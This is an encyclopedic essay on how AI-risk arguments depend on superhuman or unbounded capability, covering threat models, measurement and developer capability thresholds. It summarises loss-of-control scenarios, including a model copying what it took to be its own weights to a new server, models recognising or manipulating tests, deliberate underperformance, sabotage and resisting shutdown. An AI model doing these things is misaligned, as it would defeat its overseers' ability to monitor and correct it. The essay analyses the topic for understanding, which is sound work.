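# Superhuman and Unbounded Capability in Arguments about AI Risk

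## The capability premise in arguments about AI catastrophe

Any argument that artificial intelligence could cause a catastrophe needs a capability premise, which is a claim about what the AI would be able to do. Some writers assume only that the AI would be better than people at a handful of important tasks. Others describe a machine that can invent any technology, break into any computer and talk anyone into anything. Critics often dismiss the worry by arguing that no machine could be that capable, and defenders reply that their argument does not require such a machine.

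The worry is about as old as the computer. Alan Turing, I. J. Good and Norbert Wiener all raised it, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), an assessment that drew on more than 100 experts. Experts still disagree about whether human extinction is a plausible outcome. Those who consider it implausible either think AI will never develop the necessary abilities or expect monitoring to catch dangerous behaviour in time.

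### Terms

A threat model is a step-by-step account of how a harm would come about, including what the AI must be able to do. For example, to copy itself onto servers its developer does not control, an AI would have to get hold of its own weights (the numbers, learned in training, that determine its output), rent computers, and pass the identity checks that cloud companies run on new customers. Researchers can then test each step separately. Bengio and colleagues reported in February 2026 that models could not yet reliably pass such identity checks, although in one laboratory study, researchers presented a model with weights as its own and it copied them to a new server.

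A misaligned AI pursues aims its developers and users did not intend. This can happen without anyone being malicious or even careless. In one experiment that Bengio and colleagues describe, researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that was always in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old location. It still navigated the level well, but it had learned to reach that location instead of collecting the coin.

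In a takeover, AI systems gain control over the future and people cannot regain it. Misalignment alone does not produce this outcome. As Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) point out in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, people might keep control of a misaligned system if their safety measures are good enough. Bengio and colleagues list three conditions for losing control: the AI has the capabilities to undermine human control, it has a propensity to do so, and people have deployed it where it has the opportunity.

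Catastrophe, extinction and permanent loss of control are different outcomes, though writers on the subject conflate them. A catastrophe is harm on a very large scale, which people sometimes recover from. Extinction is the death of everyone. Permanent loss of control could leave people alive, perhaps even comfortable, but unable to change course. The phrase "existential risk" covers extinction and any equally permanent ruin of humanity's prospects. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), at the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, grade loss of control by how badly it affects people and how hard it is to interrupt. The lowest grade, "deviation", causes some harm and is fairly easy to contain. "Bounded" loss of control does great damage and is difficult, and perhaps very costly, to contain. "Strict" loss of control, such as extinction, is maximally severe and permanent.

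People can also lose control without an AI seizing it. In what Bengio and colleagues call passive loss of control, societies come to rely on AI for so many decisions that human control erodes. The AI has to be useful and widely trusted, but it doesn't have to defeat anyone, so an argument for this outcome can assume much less capability than an argument that AI will kill everybody.

### The basic argument

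In *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (2022), Katja Grace wrote out the standard argument for existential risk from AI in order to look for holes in it. Grace, a researcher at AI Impacts, which studies the likely effects of advanced AI, pieced the argument together from her reading and many conversations with people who worry about the risk. The argument has three premises.

1. If people build superhuman AI systems, any given system is likely to be goal-directed. Companies have reason to want this, because a system that can take an objective and work out the plan saves them the planning. Training might also produce goal-directedness by accident, and some theorists argue that a system with loosely held goals faces pressure to pursue them more consistently.
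2. If those systems are goal-directed, the outcomes they aim for will probably be about as bad, by human lights, as an empty universe. Nobody has a good way to specify human goals, and most other goals give a system reason to seize whatever resources it can. Some bad goals are also useful for a while: an AI that maximises a company's revenue could serve its owner well until it had the influence to do so at everyone else's expense. And even if people settled on good goals, training might instil different ones.
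3. If most goal-directed superhuman systems have bad goals, the future will very likely be bad, because such systems would be capable of taking control of it from people.

The third premise, the capability premise, is that AI could overpower humanity. Grace describes two ways this might happen. In the first, AI destroys humanity quickly, using extraordinary abilities at designing technology or at strategic scheming. It might get these abilities by becoming exceptionally intelligent, perhaps through a cycle of self-improvement, or it might simply come across highly destructive ideas just beyond human reach. In the second, AI systems gradually accumulate money, influence and resources faster than people do, until they control most of what matters.

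Grace defines "superhuman" modestly, as "somewhat more capable than the most capable human". This makes the first two premises easier to accept but the third harder, because the third has to get from an AI somewhat better than the best human to a group of AIs that can take the future away from billions of people with governments, armies and computers of their own. She doubts that step for several reasons, one being that intelligence may not be an overwhelming advantage.

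*A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) describes the philosopher Joe Carlsmith's version of the premise, in which the AI outperforms the best humans on some set of tasks that bring significant power to whoever does them at an advanced level. His examples include scientific research, military and political strategy, engineering and persuasion. This version still only compares the AI with people, and it leaves out skills that have no bearing on power.

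A modest premise also fits corporations, though, as Grace shows by rewriting the argument with "corporation" in place of "AI system". Corporations pursue goals that differ from those of humanity at large, do things far beyond any individual, and seek power. The rewritten argument concludes that corporations will take the future from us, which hardly anyone believes. The two cases may differ for good reasons. Corporations consist of people, who can rein them in somewhat, and perhaps corporations are not smart enough or not coherent enough. But the original argument then has to include whichever reason applies. If the reason is that corporations are not smart enough, its defenders need to give some account of how much smarter an AI would have to be.

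### The charge of omnipotence

Critics think the argument's defenders bridge that gap by quietly assuming an AI that can do anything.

Milton Mueller, a professor of public policy at Georgia Tech, made the case at length in *Artificial General Intelligence*, published in the *Journal of Cyber Policy* in December 2025. Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, usually means a hypothetical AI that matches or beats people at nearly all intellectual tasks. Mueller reviewed writing on it from computer science, economics and philosophy. The Internet Governance Project, which he directs, listed three fallacies when it announced an earlier version of the paper. The first is the belief that a machine can have general intelligence of the human kind. The second is anthropomorphism, or crediting machines with human-like goals, desires and an urge to survive. The third is the assumption of omnipotence,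 which holds that superior calculating ability would give an AGI unlimited control over physical resources and social institutions.

Mueller's reply to the last assumption is largely about physical power. According to Georgia Tech's summary of the paper, for people to lose control of an AI permanently, the AI would need something like robots to act for it, a source of energy, and the infrastructure to maintain itself. A data centre cannot get these without human help. Physics also limits how big a machine can be and how much it can compute. Mueller adds that engineers can correct a machine that goes wrong. He cites a boat-racing video game in which an AI went in circles because this scored more points than winning the race. He attributes this to a flaw in the reward structure, the kind of flaw that programmers can repair.

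The physical argument works well against an AI that is supposed to gain control by thinking alone, but it is much weaker against an AI that has help. Every dictator depends on other people for food, electricity and soldiers, and that dependence does not put those people in charge. People also give AI systems many ways to act in the world because doing so is useful. Bengio and colleagues mention internet access, authority to run code and permission to make payments. A faulty system can be repaired only if someone notices the fault and the system does not interfere. The boat met both conditions, but people disagree about whether a far more capable misaligned system would, since it might hide what it was doing or resist being shut down.

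Kevin Kelly, a writer on technology, had made a broader attack some years earlier in *The Myth of a Superhuman AI*, an essay on his website, The Technium. He listed five assumptions behind the fear of AI takeover that he considered unsupported, the fourth being that intelligence "can be expanded without limit". He argued that no other physical quantity is known to be infinite, and he saw no reason to think that intelligence is, or that its ceiling is far above us. He also denied that intelligence is a single quantity. A squirrel remembers the locations of thousands of acorns, which no person can do, yet nobody concludes that squirrels are smarter than people. He used the name "thinkism" for the hope that a brilliant enough machine could solve any problem quickly. He argued that physicists a thousand times smarter than today's would still need a particle collider to learn anything new about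 subatomic particles, and that experiments on living cells can go no faster than the cells' own processes.

Kelly is surely right that intelligence has limits, but it doesn't follow that they are near. Speed is one of his own examples of a finite quantity, and light travels tens of millions of times faster than a sprinter. Part of his essay is also out of date. Kelly found no evidence that AI performance was doubling at regular intervals, but Bengio and colleagues report that the length of task an AI agent can complete on its own has doubled about every seven months since 2019. Kelly never claimed certainty, and he put the chance of a superhuman AI takeover above zero, comparing it to an asteroid strike.

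Mueller's and Kelly's objections both involve the distinction between capability and power, which the word "intelligence" tends to blur. Capability is how reliably a system can achieve a given result with stated resources, time and opposition. Power is actual control over resources, people and events. A chess program that beats every living player has great capability at chess but no power, while an heir to a throne may have great power but little capability.

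The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor base their argument on this distinction in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). Unlike Kelly, they accept that AI capabilities will probably keep increasing indefinitely, but they dispute that power must follow. They argue that people can intervene by stopping capable systems from acquiring power or by trying to make sure that powerful systems do no harm. Those who fear superintelligence mostly consider the first approach hopeless and pursue the second through alignment. Narayanan and Kapoor favor the first, using audits, monitoring, automatic cut-offs, and a rule from computer security that gives each system only the access its task requires.

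This position is stronger than one that relies on a ceiling on capability, because it still holds if the ceiling turns out to be high. But it requires people to keep the restrictions in place. Narayanan and Kapoor expect a constant temptation to let AI carry out larger tasks from start to finish, though they think the resulting errors will discourage it. They leave military AI out of their analysis.

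### Testing whether an assumption carries the argument

An argument about AI catastrophe may assume omnipotence without needing it, so pointing out the assumption does little to show that the argument fails. To test whether the argument needs it, one can remove the assumption and see whether the conclusion still follows. If it does, refuting the assumption does not refute the argument. Otherwise, the next step is to see whether a weaker assumption would support the conclusion.

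Grace's third premise includes a rapid route and a gradual one, and only one version of the rapid route needs the assumption that AI could become capable without limit. In that version, the AI wins by designing weapons that nobody could imagine or resist, so without the assumption nothing explains why it would win. The version that relies on destructive ideas just beyond human reach still works, provided somebody can give a reason to think such ideas exist. The gradual route hardly changes. AI systems that did slightly better than people in business and politics could come out ahead over time, just as a casino gets rich on an edge of a few per cent by playing many hands. They would have to keep what they won, however, and Grace points out that the earnings may go to their human owners, which raises a doubt about power that greater capability would not settle by itself.

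The removal test can therefore change an argument's conclusion without refuting it. Without the assumption of unlimited capability, the claim that AI could kill everyone within days loses much of its support, while the claim that AI could, over several decades, end up in permanent control keeps most of it. A critic who refutes the first claim still has to address the second.

Sometimes the assumption is part of a definition, where it is easy to miss. Stix and colleagues collected definitions of loss of control and found that they differ on how capable the AI must be. The Gladstone Action Plan, a policy document, describes an AI "so capable that it escapes all human efforts to contain its impact". That wording makes extreme capability part of what loss of control means. The computer scientist Stuart Russell refers only to a "sufficiently capable machine", without specifying how capable is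 sufficient.

### Three questions to ask of any such argument

A useful description of the capability that an argument for AI catastrophe requires includes a task, the opposition the AI would face and the outcome that is supposed to follow. "Superintelligence" is too vague. Persuasion, for example, could mean persuading one bank clerk to approve a transfer or persuading a whole electorate to give up voting, and evidence that an AI can do the first is poor evidence that it can do the second.

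The limits that Kelly and Mueller describe bear on whether that much capability is possible, but a limit refutes an argument only if it falls below the capability the argument requires. The laws of physics rule out an all-powerful machine, but that doesn't rule out a catastrophe if a much less capable machine could cause one.

To assess whether AI already has that capability or is close to it, Uuk and colleagues examined 19 studies of eight properties that could contribute to loss of control, including strategic deception, persuasion and the ability to replicate autonomously. They judged the evidence for six of the eight "weakly plausible", a grade that describes the strength and direction of the evidence and is not an estimate of probability. Their sample includes no models from after mid-2025. Bengio and colleagues wrote in February 2026 that AI agents could not yet operate on their own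 for as long as a loss of control would require, but by their own figure this ability doubles every seven months, so such a judgement soon goes out of date. Testing newer models will not remove every difficulty. No study in Uuk and colleagues' sample came close enough to real-world conditions to earn their top mark for realism, and they suspect that no responsible experiment on the most dangerous abilities could.

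## What "superhuman" and "unbounded" mean, and how capability is measured

A system has superhuman capability at a task if it performs better than the best humans. It would have unbounded capability if it could achieve any physically possible result, with no practical limit from data, time, resources or opponents. A machine could greatly outperform every human at every task and still be far from unbounded. Writers on AI risk use both ideas and several in between, and often call more than one of them "superintelligence".

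| Notion | What it takes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Expert level | Doing a task as well as skilled professionals do | A program that plays chess like a strong tournament player |
| Superhuman at one task | Doing it better than any human | The chess engine Stockfish |
| Superhuman at nearly all tasks | Doing nearly everything better than any human, usually by a wide margin | Hypothetical |
| Best possible under given constraints | Doing as well as anything could with the same information, time and resources | A program that never errs at tic-tac-toe |
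| Unbounded | Achieving any result that physics allows, whatever the constraints | Hypothetical |

These terms describe different properties rather than degrees of one. The tic-tac-toe program in the table plays perfectly, but it can do nothing else, and a careful child can always draw against it.

### Better than whom, and at what

*Position: Levels of AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023), a Google DeepMind paper, puts numbers on the lower part of this ladder. It ranks a system against adults who have the relevant skill, so a program that writes English is compared with people who are literate and fluent in English. A "competent" system reaches at least the 50th percentile of that group, an "expert" system the 90th and a "virtuoso" the 99th. A "superhuman" system outperforms everyone. The paper also separates narrow systems, which have one clearly defined task or set of tasks,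 from general ones, which handle a wide range of non-physical tasks and can learn new skills. Stockfish is superhuman and narrow, as is AlphaFold, which predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from its amino acid sequence. The paper reserves "artificial superintelligence" (ASI) for systems that are both superhuman and general.

Morris and colleagues assign a general system a level if it reaches that level on most tasks, but they leave open which tasks count and what share of them is enough. According to *Defining AI Agents* (2026), Kasirzadeh and Gabriel objected that this approach treats generality as all or nothing. Their own paper, *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025), proposed five grades of generality instead. The objection matters for arguments about risk because an AI could be better than anyone at chemistry and programming but mediocre at much else.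 It would be just as useful to somebody making a weapon whether or not it counted as a superintelligence, which depends on how tasks are counted. Morris and colleagues also note that an AI that acquired strong chemical engineering skills before strong ethical reasoning might be dangerous.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the best-known definition of superintelligence, a mind that thinks far better than people do in nearly every field they care about. *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) includes it in a collection of competing definitions. In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Bostrom distinguished three forms. A speed superintelligence does what a human mind can do, but much faster. A collective superintelligence consists of many lesser minds, organised so well that together they far outperform any existing group. A quality superintelligence thinks at least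 as fast as a person and much better, roughly as people think better than chimpanzees do.

An argument about catastrophe can depend on which form of superintelligence it assumes. A speed superintelligence could do a century of mathematics in a month, but it would still have to wait for a bacterial culture to grow. A collective superintelligence could pursue thousands of projects at once, and to an outsider it might look like an extremely well-run company. Only a quality superintelligence would need ideas that a clever human could not have had. It is the hardest of the three to describe because humans cannot say what those ideas would be.

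The speed and collective forms are also easier to foresee. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) lists advantages that digital minds have and that grow as computers improve. A developer can copy an AI and everything it has learned, run many copies at once, speed them up, and let all of them learn from each copy's experience. A company with an AI as good as one competent engineer could therefore have ten thousand such engineers as soon as it could pay for the computers.

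Genewein and colleagues, who also mostly work at Google DeepMind, set a much higher bar for ASI than Morris and colleagues did. Their ASI has to beat large groups of experts, as well as individuals, at virtually every task. They imagine tens of thousands of well-coordinated specialists working on one problem for ten years with the technology of 2010. The ASI would have to outperform them reliably, in perhaps a tenth of the time. The specialists are limited to 2010 technology because better tools make people more capable, and without a cut-off date humans could in theory match any ASI by building one and asking it for the answer. Shane Legg and Allan Dafoe co-wrote both papers, so the same researchers have used "ASI" both for a system that beats any one person and for one that beats an entire research field.

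Neither version is unbounded. Genewein and colleagues write that ASI would be "neither omniscient nor omnipotent", and they do not guarantee that it could cure ageing or reshape matter at will.

They also describe what lies at the top of the scale. Legg and the computer scientist Marcus Hutter proposed a score for general intelligence that averages an agent's performance over every task a computer could in principle simulate:

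Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) · V(π, μ)

Here π is the agent, μ is an environment that gives rewards, and V is the total reward the agent can expect to collect there. K is the length of the shortest computer program that produces the environment, so the factor 2^(−K) gives simple environments more weight than complicated ones. Hutter's theoretical agent AIXI gets the highest possible score by definition. No program can complete the calculation AIXI requires, though real systems could come closer and closer to it. Even the best possible agent can't do everything, and would do badly at some tasks. If a prize is hidden at random behind one of two doors and the agent gets a single guess, AIXI wins half the time.

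### Efficiency and uncontainability

Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers on AI risk, added two notions on the reference site Arbital of how a more capable agent appears to a less capable one. One is efficiency. An agent is efficient relative to you in some domain if you can't tell whether its estimates are too high or too low, and can't name an action that would serve its goals better than the one it chose. For example, an amateur chess player who thinks he has found a better move than Stockfish's should assume he has overlooked something.

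An agent is cognitively uncontainable, relative to you, if you can't survey all the strategies open to it. Such an agent may do something you never considered. A grandmaster is uncontainable relative to a chess beginner, but still can't win from every position.

Efficiency and uncontainability both describe a relation between two minds, so neither amounts to unbounded capability. Uncontainability is a good reason to distrust a safety plan based on listing what an AI might try and blocking each item, but it is not evidence that any particular feat is possible.

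### Capability as a probability

Because capability is a matter of reliability under stated conditions, one can write it as a probability:

P(success | task, resources, time, opposition)

The upright bar means "given". An AI is superhuman at a task if its probability of success is higher than the best human's under the same conditions, though that probability may still be low. Suppose the best human investor beats the market in 55 years out of 100 and an AI does so in 58. The AI is superhuman even though it fails in the other 42 years. An unbounded AI would have a probability close to 1 of achieving any physically possible result, almost regardless of the conditions.

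Small advantages can add up to large ones. In a plan of 100 steps, all of which have to work, a person might get each step right 95 per cent of the time and an AI 99 per cent. If the steps are independent and neither can recover from a mistake, the person completes the plan about 0.6 per cent of the time (0.95 to the power of 100) and the AI about 37 per cent. The AI is only four percentage points better at each step but about 60 times as likely to finish. It still fails almost two times in three, so a plan that requires it to make no mistakes is a bad one.

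Stories about AI takeover often leave out how many attempts the AI gets, though this can matter more than how clever it is. An attack that works 5 per cent of the time has about a 95 per cent chance of succeeding at least once in 60 independent attempts. If defenders notice the first failure and switch the AI off, the chance stays at 5 per cent. An AI that copies itself widely might get many attempts, while one that has to act against its developer from inside a closely watched data centre might get one.

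The resources a task requires also change over time. Genewein and colleagues estimate that improvements in hardware and software cut the computing cost of a fixed AI workload by at least a factor of four each year. At that rate, a job that costs $1 billion today would cost about $250,000 in six years. A small group could then afford some tasks that only the largest companies can afford now, even if AI never became more intelligent.

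### Headroom: tic-tac-toe and chess

Headroom is the distance between the best human performance at a task and the best performance possible. Tic-tac-toe has none, because a careful player can always draw, even against a superintelligence. *Exploring the Constraints on Artificial General Intelligence* (2022) uses game theory to define superhuman AI in a way that allows for tasks without headroom. The AI must outperform human players in at least one game and do no worse than they do in any other, and experts must judge that it plays every game at least as well as an average player. An AI that won at Go and drew every other game would meet this definition.

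In chess there is a good deal of headroom, and the Elo rating system gives a way to measure it. If one player's rating is D points above another's, the stronger player's expected score per game is

1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400))

where a win counts as 1 and a draw as one half. A gap of 400 points gives about 0.91. The best engines are something like 800 points above the best humans, although the comparison is rough because the two now seldom meet in rated games. With a gap of 800 the formula becomes 1/(1 + 10^(−2)), or about 0.99. Over 100 games the engine might win 98 and draw 2.

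We don't know how much better a perfect player would be than today's chess engines. Top engines draw with each other so often from the normal starting position that organisers give them lopsided openings to get decisive games. This suggests that a perfect player would not beat today's engines nearly as heavily as they beat humans, though it might still punish errors nobody has noticed yet.

An expected score of 0.99 also assumes that both sides start with equal forces. If Stockfish has only a king and a beginner has a king and a queen, Stockfish cannot win, because a lone king cannot give checkmate. The best result it can get is a draw, and only if the beginner blunders. In less extreme lost positions, an engine can still win, but only if its opponent makes a mistake.

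Games at odds, in which the stronger side starts without one of its pieces, show how large a handicap an engine can overcome because its human opponents make mistakes. In 2020 the grandmaster David Smerdon played six games against the engine Komodo, which started each game without a knight, and Smerdon won the match 5–1. Versions of the open-source engine Leela Chess Zero trained especially for odds play have since beaten grandmasters despite starting without a knight, in blitz games, where each side has only a few minutes for the whole game. Another version starts without its queen, the strongest piece, and still wins most of its blitz games against ordinary online players.

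These versions improved by steering toward complicated positions in which people make mistakes. An ordinary engine chooses moves by assuming the opponent will reply perfectly, which is little help in a lost position because every move loses to perfect replies. Nor is it efficient in Yudkowsky's sense in such a position, since a human coach could correctly advise it to avoid trading pieces. The advantage of the odds versions shrinks when the human has time to think, can keep the position simple, and can exchange pieces until the extra knight or queen decides the game.

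Superior skill, then, can make up for a surprisingly large shortage of resources, but how large depends on how often the opponent makes mistakes and how much time the opponent has. We can't use chess to calculate how much military strength a given advantage in intelligence would offset, because the conditions differ. Both chess players see the whole board and neither can add pieces from outside, whereas an AI might recruit allies or earn money during the contest. It might also lack information that it couldn't work out by thinking.

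### How researchers measure capability

A claim that an AI is superhuman needs a human baseline, meaning a measurement of how well people do the same task. Such baselines are often missing or poor. Google DeepMind's *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) found that existing tests do not cover the full breadth of human thinking and "lack robust comparisons to human performance". The comparison also depends heavily on who the humans are and what conditions they work under. An AI that beats undergraduates at a biology test may still lose to a virologist, and one that beats a virologist working alone for an hour may lose to a laboratory team with a month.

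Researchers also have to decide which tools the humans may use. Morris and colleagues left this open but suggested that it should depend on the task. For example, when judging a self-driving car's safety, it makes more sense to compare it with drivers who have modern safety aids, since real drivers have them.

Uplift trials measure how much using an AI improves a person's performance at a task. Researchers randomly assign people to work with or without the AI, then compare the two groups. If 10 of 100 novices completed a laboratory procedure unaided and 25 of another 100 completed it with a chatbot's help, the uplift would be 15 percentage points. The chatbot could provide this uplift even if it couldn't do the whole procedure or outperform an expert at any part of it. It might only supply the one piece of practical knowledge that novices lack.

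Another method is to put the AI in a simulated environment. Testers might build a network of virtual computers for it to break into, or give it a job at an invented company and see whether it sabotages the work. They can control the resources, time and opposition, and repeat the test as often as they like. The opposition is the hardest part to get right, because a simulated network without active defenders is easier to attack than one monitored by a security team. Models may also notice that they are being tested. The *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which sets out how Claude's developer Anthropic manages catastrophic risks, accounts for the possibility that AI will become better at detecting and manipulating tests.

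Single tests go out of date as models improve, and companies do not all use the same ones. The research group Epoch AI therefore combines many tests into the Epoch Capabilities Index. Its method, which Genewein and colleagues call benchmark stitching, estimates a capability C for every model and a difficulty D for every test, choosing the values that best fit the known scores:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

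The number a measures how sharply a test separates weaker models from stronger ones. The curve has the same form as the Elo formula, with tests in place of opponents. If some models have taken both an old easy test and a new hard one, Epoch can place models that took only one of the tests on the same scale.

The scale has no natural zero and no maximum. Epoch fixed it by giving 130 points to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model, and 150 to OpenAI's GPT-5, released a year later. A rising score shows that models are improving relative to other models on the kinds of tasks in the tests, but not how far they are from the best possible performance. A single number also doesn't show which abilities are improving, so two models with equal scores could differ greatly in hacking ability.

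### Why a test shows what a model can do at least

A model that succeeds at a task has shown that it can do it, at least under the conditions of the test. A failure is harder to interpret, because the model may lack the ability, or it may have refused, misunderstood the instructions, lacked a tool, or deliberately done badly. In a milder case, Morris and colleagues rated the image generator DALL-E 2 at expert level because it made better pictures than most people can draw, but thought many users would get only competent results because writing good instructions for it was too difficult.

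Testers make similar mistakes. Anthropic's history of its policy (2026) includes an October 2024 review of where the company had fallen short. Some of its tests for dangerous capabilities had left out basic techniques, such as letting a model reason step by step before answering or taking the best of several attempts. The company thought it unlikely that it had seriously underestimated its models, but anyone who later used those techniques could have got better performance from the same model without retraining it.

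Small samples add to the uncertainty. If a model fails 20 times out of 20, its true success rate under those conditions could still be as high as 14 per cent, at the usual 95 per cent confidence level. Such a result may not be reassuring when the task is stealing the model's own weights.

A good result can also mislead, because the model may have seen the answers in training or the test may be easier than the job it is meant to represent. A success therefore establishes a minimum level of capability only on the tested task, not on everything people associate with it. For example, passing a written virology exam doesn't show that a model could guide someone through laboratory work, which would need a separate test.

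Researchers call a test saturated when the best models get nearly everything right and its scores no longer distinguish between them. A mathematician and a bright twelve-year-old may both get full marks on the multiplication tables, so their equal scores don't show how much more mathematics either can do. If a model got full marks on every test in Epoch's composite index, its best-fitting capability, C, would be infinite. The curve in Epoch's formula approaches a perfect score without ever reaching it, so a higher C would always fit the results a little better. An infinite estimate would suggest that Epoch needed harder tests.

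To show that a model is too weak to be dangerous, a developer needs an upper limit on what the model can do, and tests do not supply one directly. Testers can try hard to draw out the model's best performance and add a margin for what they missed, but this gets harder as models improve. In February 2026, Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed one of its thresholds for automating AI research. It added that ruling this out with confidence was becoming harder, and that the assessments were more subjective than it would like.

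### The developers' thresholds

A capability threshold is a level of dangerous ability at which a developer commits to stronger safeguards. The leading companies publish their thresholds, so readers can check whether they are preparing for unbounded AI or for AI with more limited capabilities.

Anthropic's version dates from July 2026, and Anthropic (2026) still listed it as current on December 2. Google DeepMind's thresholds below come from the September 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has two levels, "High" and "Critical". Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI was revising the framework in August 2026.

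| Developer | Biological and chemical weapons | Computer intrusion | Persuasion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Significantly helps people with basic technical training to make known weapons; or stands in for a world-leading specialist in developing new ones | No threshold | No threshold |
| OpenAI | High: helps novices to create known threats. Critical: enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or carries out the whole process without people | High: removes bottlenecks to large-scale attacks. Critical: finds and exploits unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human guidance | Dropped in April 2025 |
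| Google DeepMind | Helps actors with low to medium resources enough to add severe harm | Helps with high-impact attacks enough to add severe harm | Systematically and substantially changes beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes settings |

None of these thresholds requires unbounded ability, and several do not require superhuman ability. Anthropic's lower threshold for weapons concerns people with, for instance, an undergraduate science degree, and a model could cross it by teaching them what many experts already know. The higher threshold concerns a team with millions of dollars and recent PhDs from leading universities. The AI would have to replace a specialist whose expertise perhaps a few hundred people in the world share, so that the team could develop a weapon capable of harm on the scale of COVID-19 or worse. That standard is demanding but not superhuman, since some people already meet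 it.

OpenAI's Critical level for computer intrusion is a higher standard. It refers to "many" well-protected systems, so a model can meet it and still be unable to break into some systems. *Path to Astra*, published on September 1, 2026, announced that OpenAI's Astra was the first model to meet the standard. OpenAI had been unsure for several weeks before that. On August 7, *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) said only that the company could not rule out that Astra was at the Critical level. Eleven days later, *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* described the evidence as preliminary. During such a period, a developer has to choose safeguards before it knows whether its model meets the standard.

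OpenAI's threshold for persuasion, which it has since abandoned, came closest to describing unbounded ability. Under the first version of its framework, a model was at the Critical level if its content could "convince almost anyone" to act on a belief contrary to their own interest. Zvi Mowshowitz quotes this definition in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* and disputes the company's reason for dropping persuasion, which was that the risk did not fit its criteria for severe harm. He accepts that society has to deal with many aspects of persuasion but denies that this relieves OpenAI of responsibility. The threshold was also too high to be useful, since a model that could persuade one voter in twenty would fall far short of "almost anyone" but could still decide a close election. Google DeepMind's threshold is lower because it covers substantial changes of belief without requiring that a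 model be able to persuade nearly everyone.

Two further Anthropic thresholds concern loss of control. One covers AI systems that people rely on heavily and that have extensive access to sensitive assets and a "moderate capacity" for independent action and subterfuge. It applies if such a system could plausibly commit irreversible sabotage that made a later global catastrophe much more likely. Most of the danger comes from the system's access, so a model could cross this threshold if people gave it more access, even if its capabilities stayed the same.

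The other threshold concerns automated research. A model meets it if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times their cost. A model also meets it if the pace of AI progress doubles, plausibly because AI is doing the research, and seems likely to keep rising. Anthropic explains that doubling means two years' progress in one, which doubling researchers' productivity might not achieve. This is the most demanding threshold in the policy, and Anthropic warns that faster AI research could bring on all the other dangers very quickly. The threshold still specifies a definite rate of progress, and progress at that rate could run into limits.

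The thresholds are judgements, and OpenAI's in particular leave a lot to whoever applies them. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critical analysis published on a forum, criticizes the document for including almost nothing on which tests would decide whether a model had crossed a line. The companies also differ on what they commit to doing once a model crosses one. Anthropic promises its own planned measures but only recommends the stricter ones that it thinks the whole industry needs, because it does not want to bind itself while competitors remain free. Still, stronger safeguards cost these companies money and drive away customers, which gives them a reason not to set thresholds lower than they think necessary. They all expect severe harm from bounded systems, which is fair evidence that the concern does not depend on omnipotence, but much weaker evidence about takeover or extinction,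 which most of the thresholds were never designed to address.

For loss of control, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* covers a broader set of abilities. These include an AI's ability to plan and act with little supervision, deceive people, recognise tests, persuade, hack, copy itself to other computers and do AI research. An AI could have any of these to a small or large degree, and Bengio and colleagues do not specify what combined level would be enough for loss of control.

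*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) argues that governments should track specific dangerous capabilities instead of waiting for AGI, a term too vague to guide officials on when to act. The paper also takes superintelligence seriously, and defines it as AI "vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks". But the terrorist attacks it describes could come much earlier, from AI that is good at virology or hacking and unremarkable at everything else. A government that waited for AI to pass a general test of intelligence could miss the point at which such attacks became possible. It could also raise the alarm too soon, over a system that did well on the test but was no help to a terrorist.

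## Comparisons between advanced AI and magic

Writers who try to convey what a superintelligence could do often compare it to magic. In these comparisons, calling an effect "magical" can mean that the person watching can't explain it or that nothing limits it. A stage magician's tricks are magical only in the first sense. Her audience may not know how she made a coin disappear, but she still has ordinary human limits.

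Whether people can explain an effect depends on what they know and has no bearing on the effect's limits. An AI could therefore use methods that nobody understands and still be unable to do most of what people feared. Arguments about AI risk go wrong when a writer shows that we would not understand a superintelligence's methods and then treats its capabilities as unbounded.

### Newton and the iPhone

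The comparison usually starts from the science fiction writer Arthur C. Clarke, who formulated three laws about technology between 1962 and 1973. The third is "Any sufficiently advanced technology is indistinguishable from magic." This law describes how technology appears to observers and doesn't imply that the technology is as free of limits as magic. In his second law, Clarke assumes that the possible has limits and advises people to find them by going a little way past them. His first law, that a distinguished but elderly scientist who calls something impossible is very probably wrong, gives more support to those who expect AI to surprise us.

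The roboticist Rodney Brooks, a former director of MIT's computer science and AI laboratory, based an objection on Clarke's third law in *The Seven Deadly Sins of AI Predictions* (MIT Technology Review, 2017). He imagined bringing Isaac Newton from the late 17th century to the chapel of Trinity College, Cambridge, and handing him an iPhone. The phone plays a film of the English countryside and some church music Newton knows, then shows his own annotated copy of the *Principia*. Newton had explained optics and gravity but never separated chemistry from alchemy, and Brooks doubts that he could have given even a rough account of the device.

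Brooks then asks what else Newton might expect the phone to do. Newton might assume that it works forever, as a prism does, because he doesn't know that it needs charging. Since it gives light without fire, he might also think that it can turn lead into gold. Brooks argues that when people can't tell where a technology's limits are, claims about it are no longer falsifiable. He often runs into this problem in debates about AGI, where people tell him that he doesn't understand how powerful it will be. He doesn't accept this as an argument, because nobody knows how to build AGI or what properties it would have. He complains that AGI quickly becomes "powerful without limit" in these debates, and objects that nothing in the universe is without limit.

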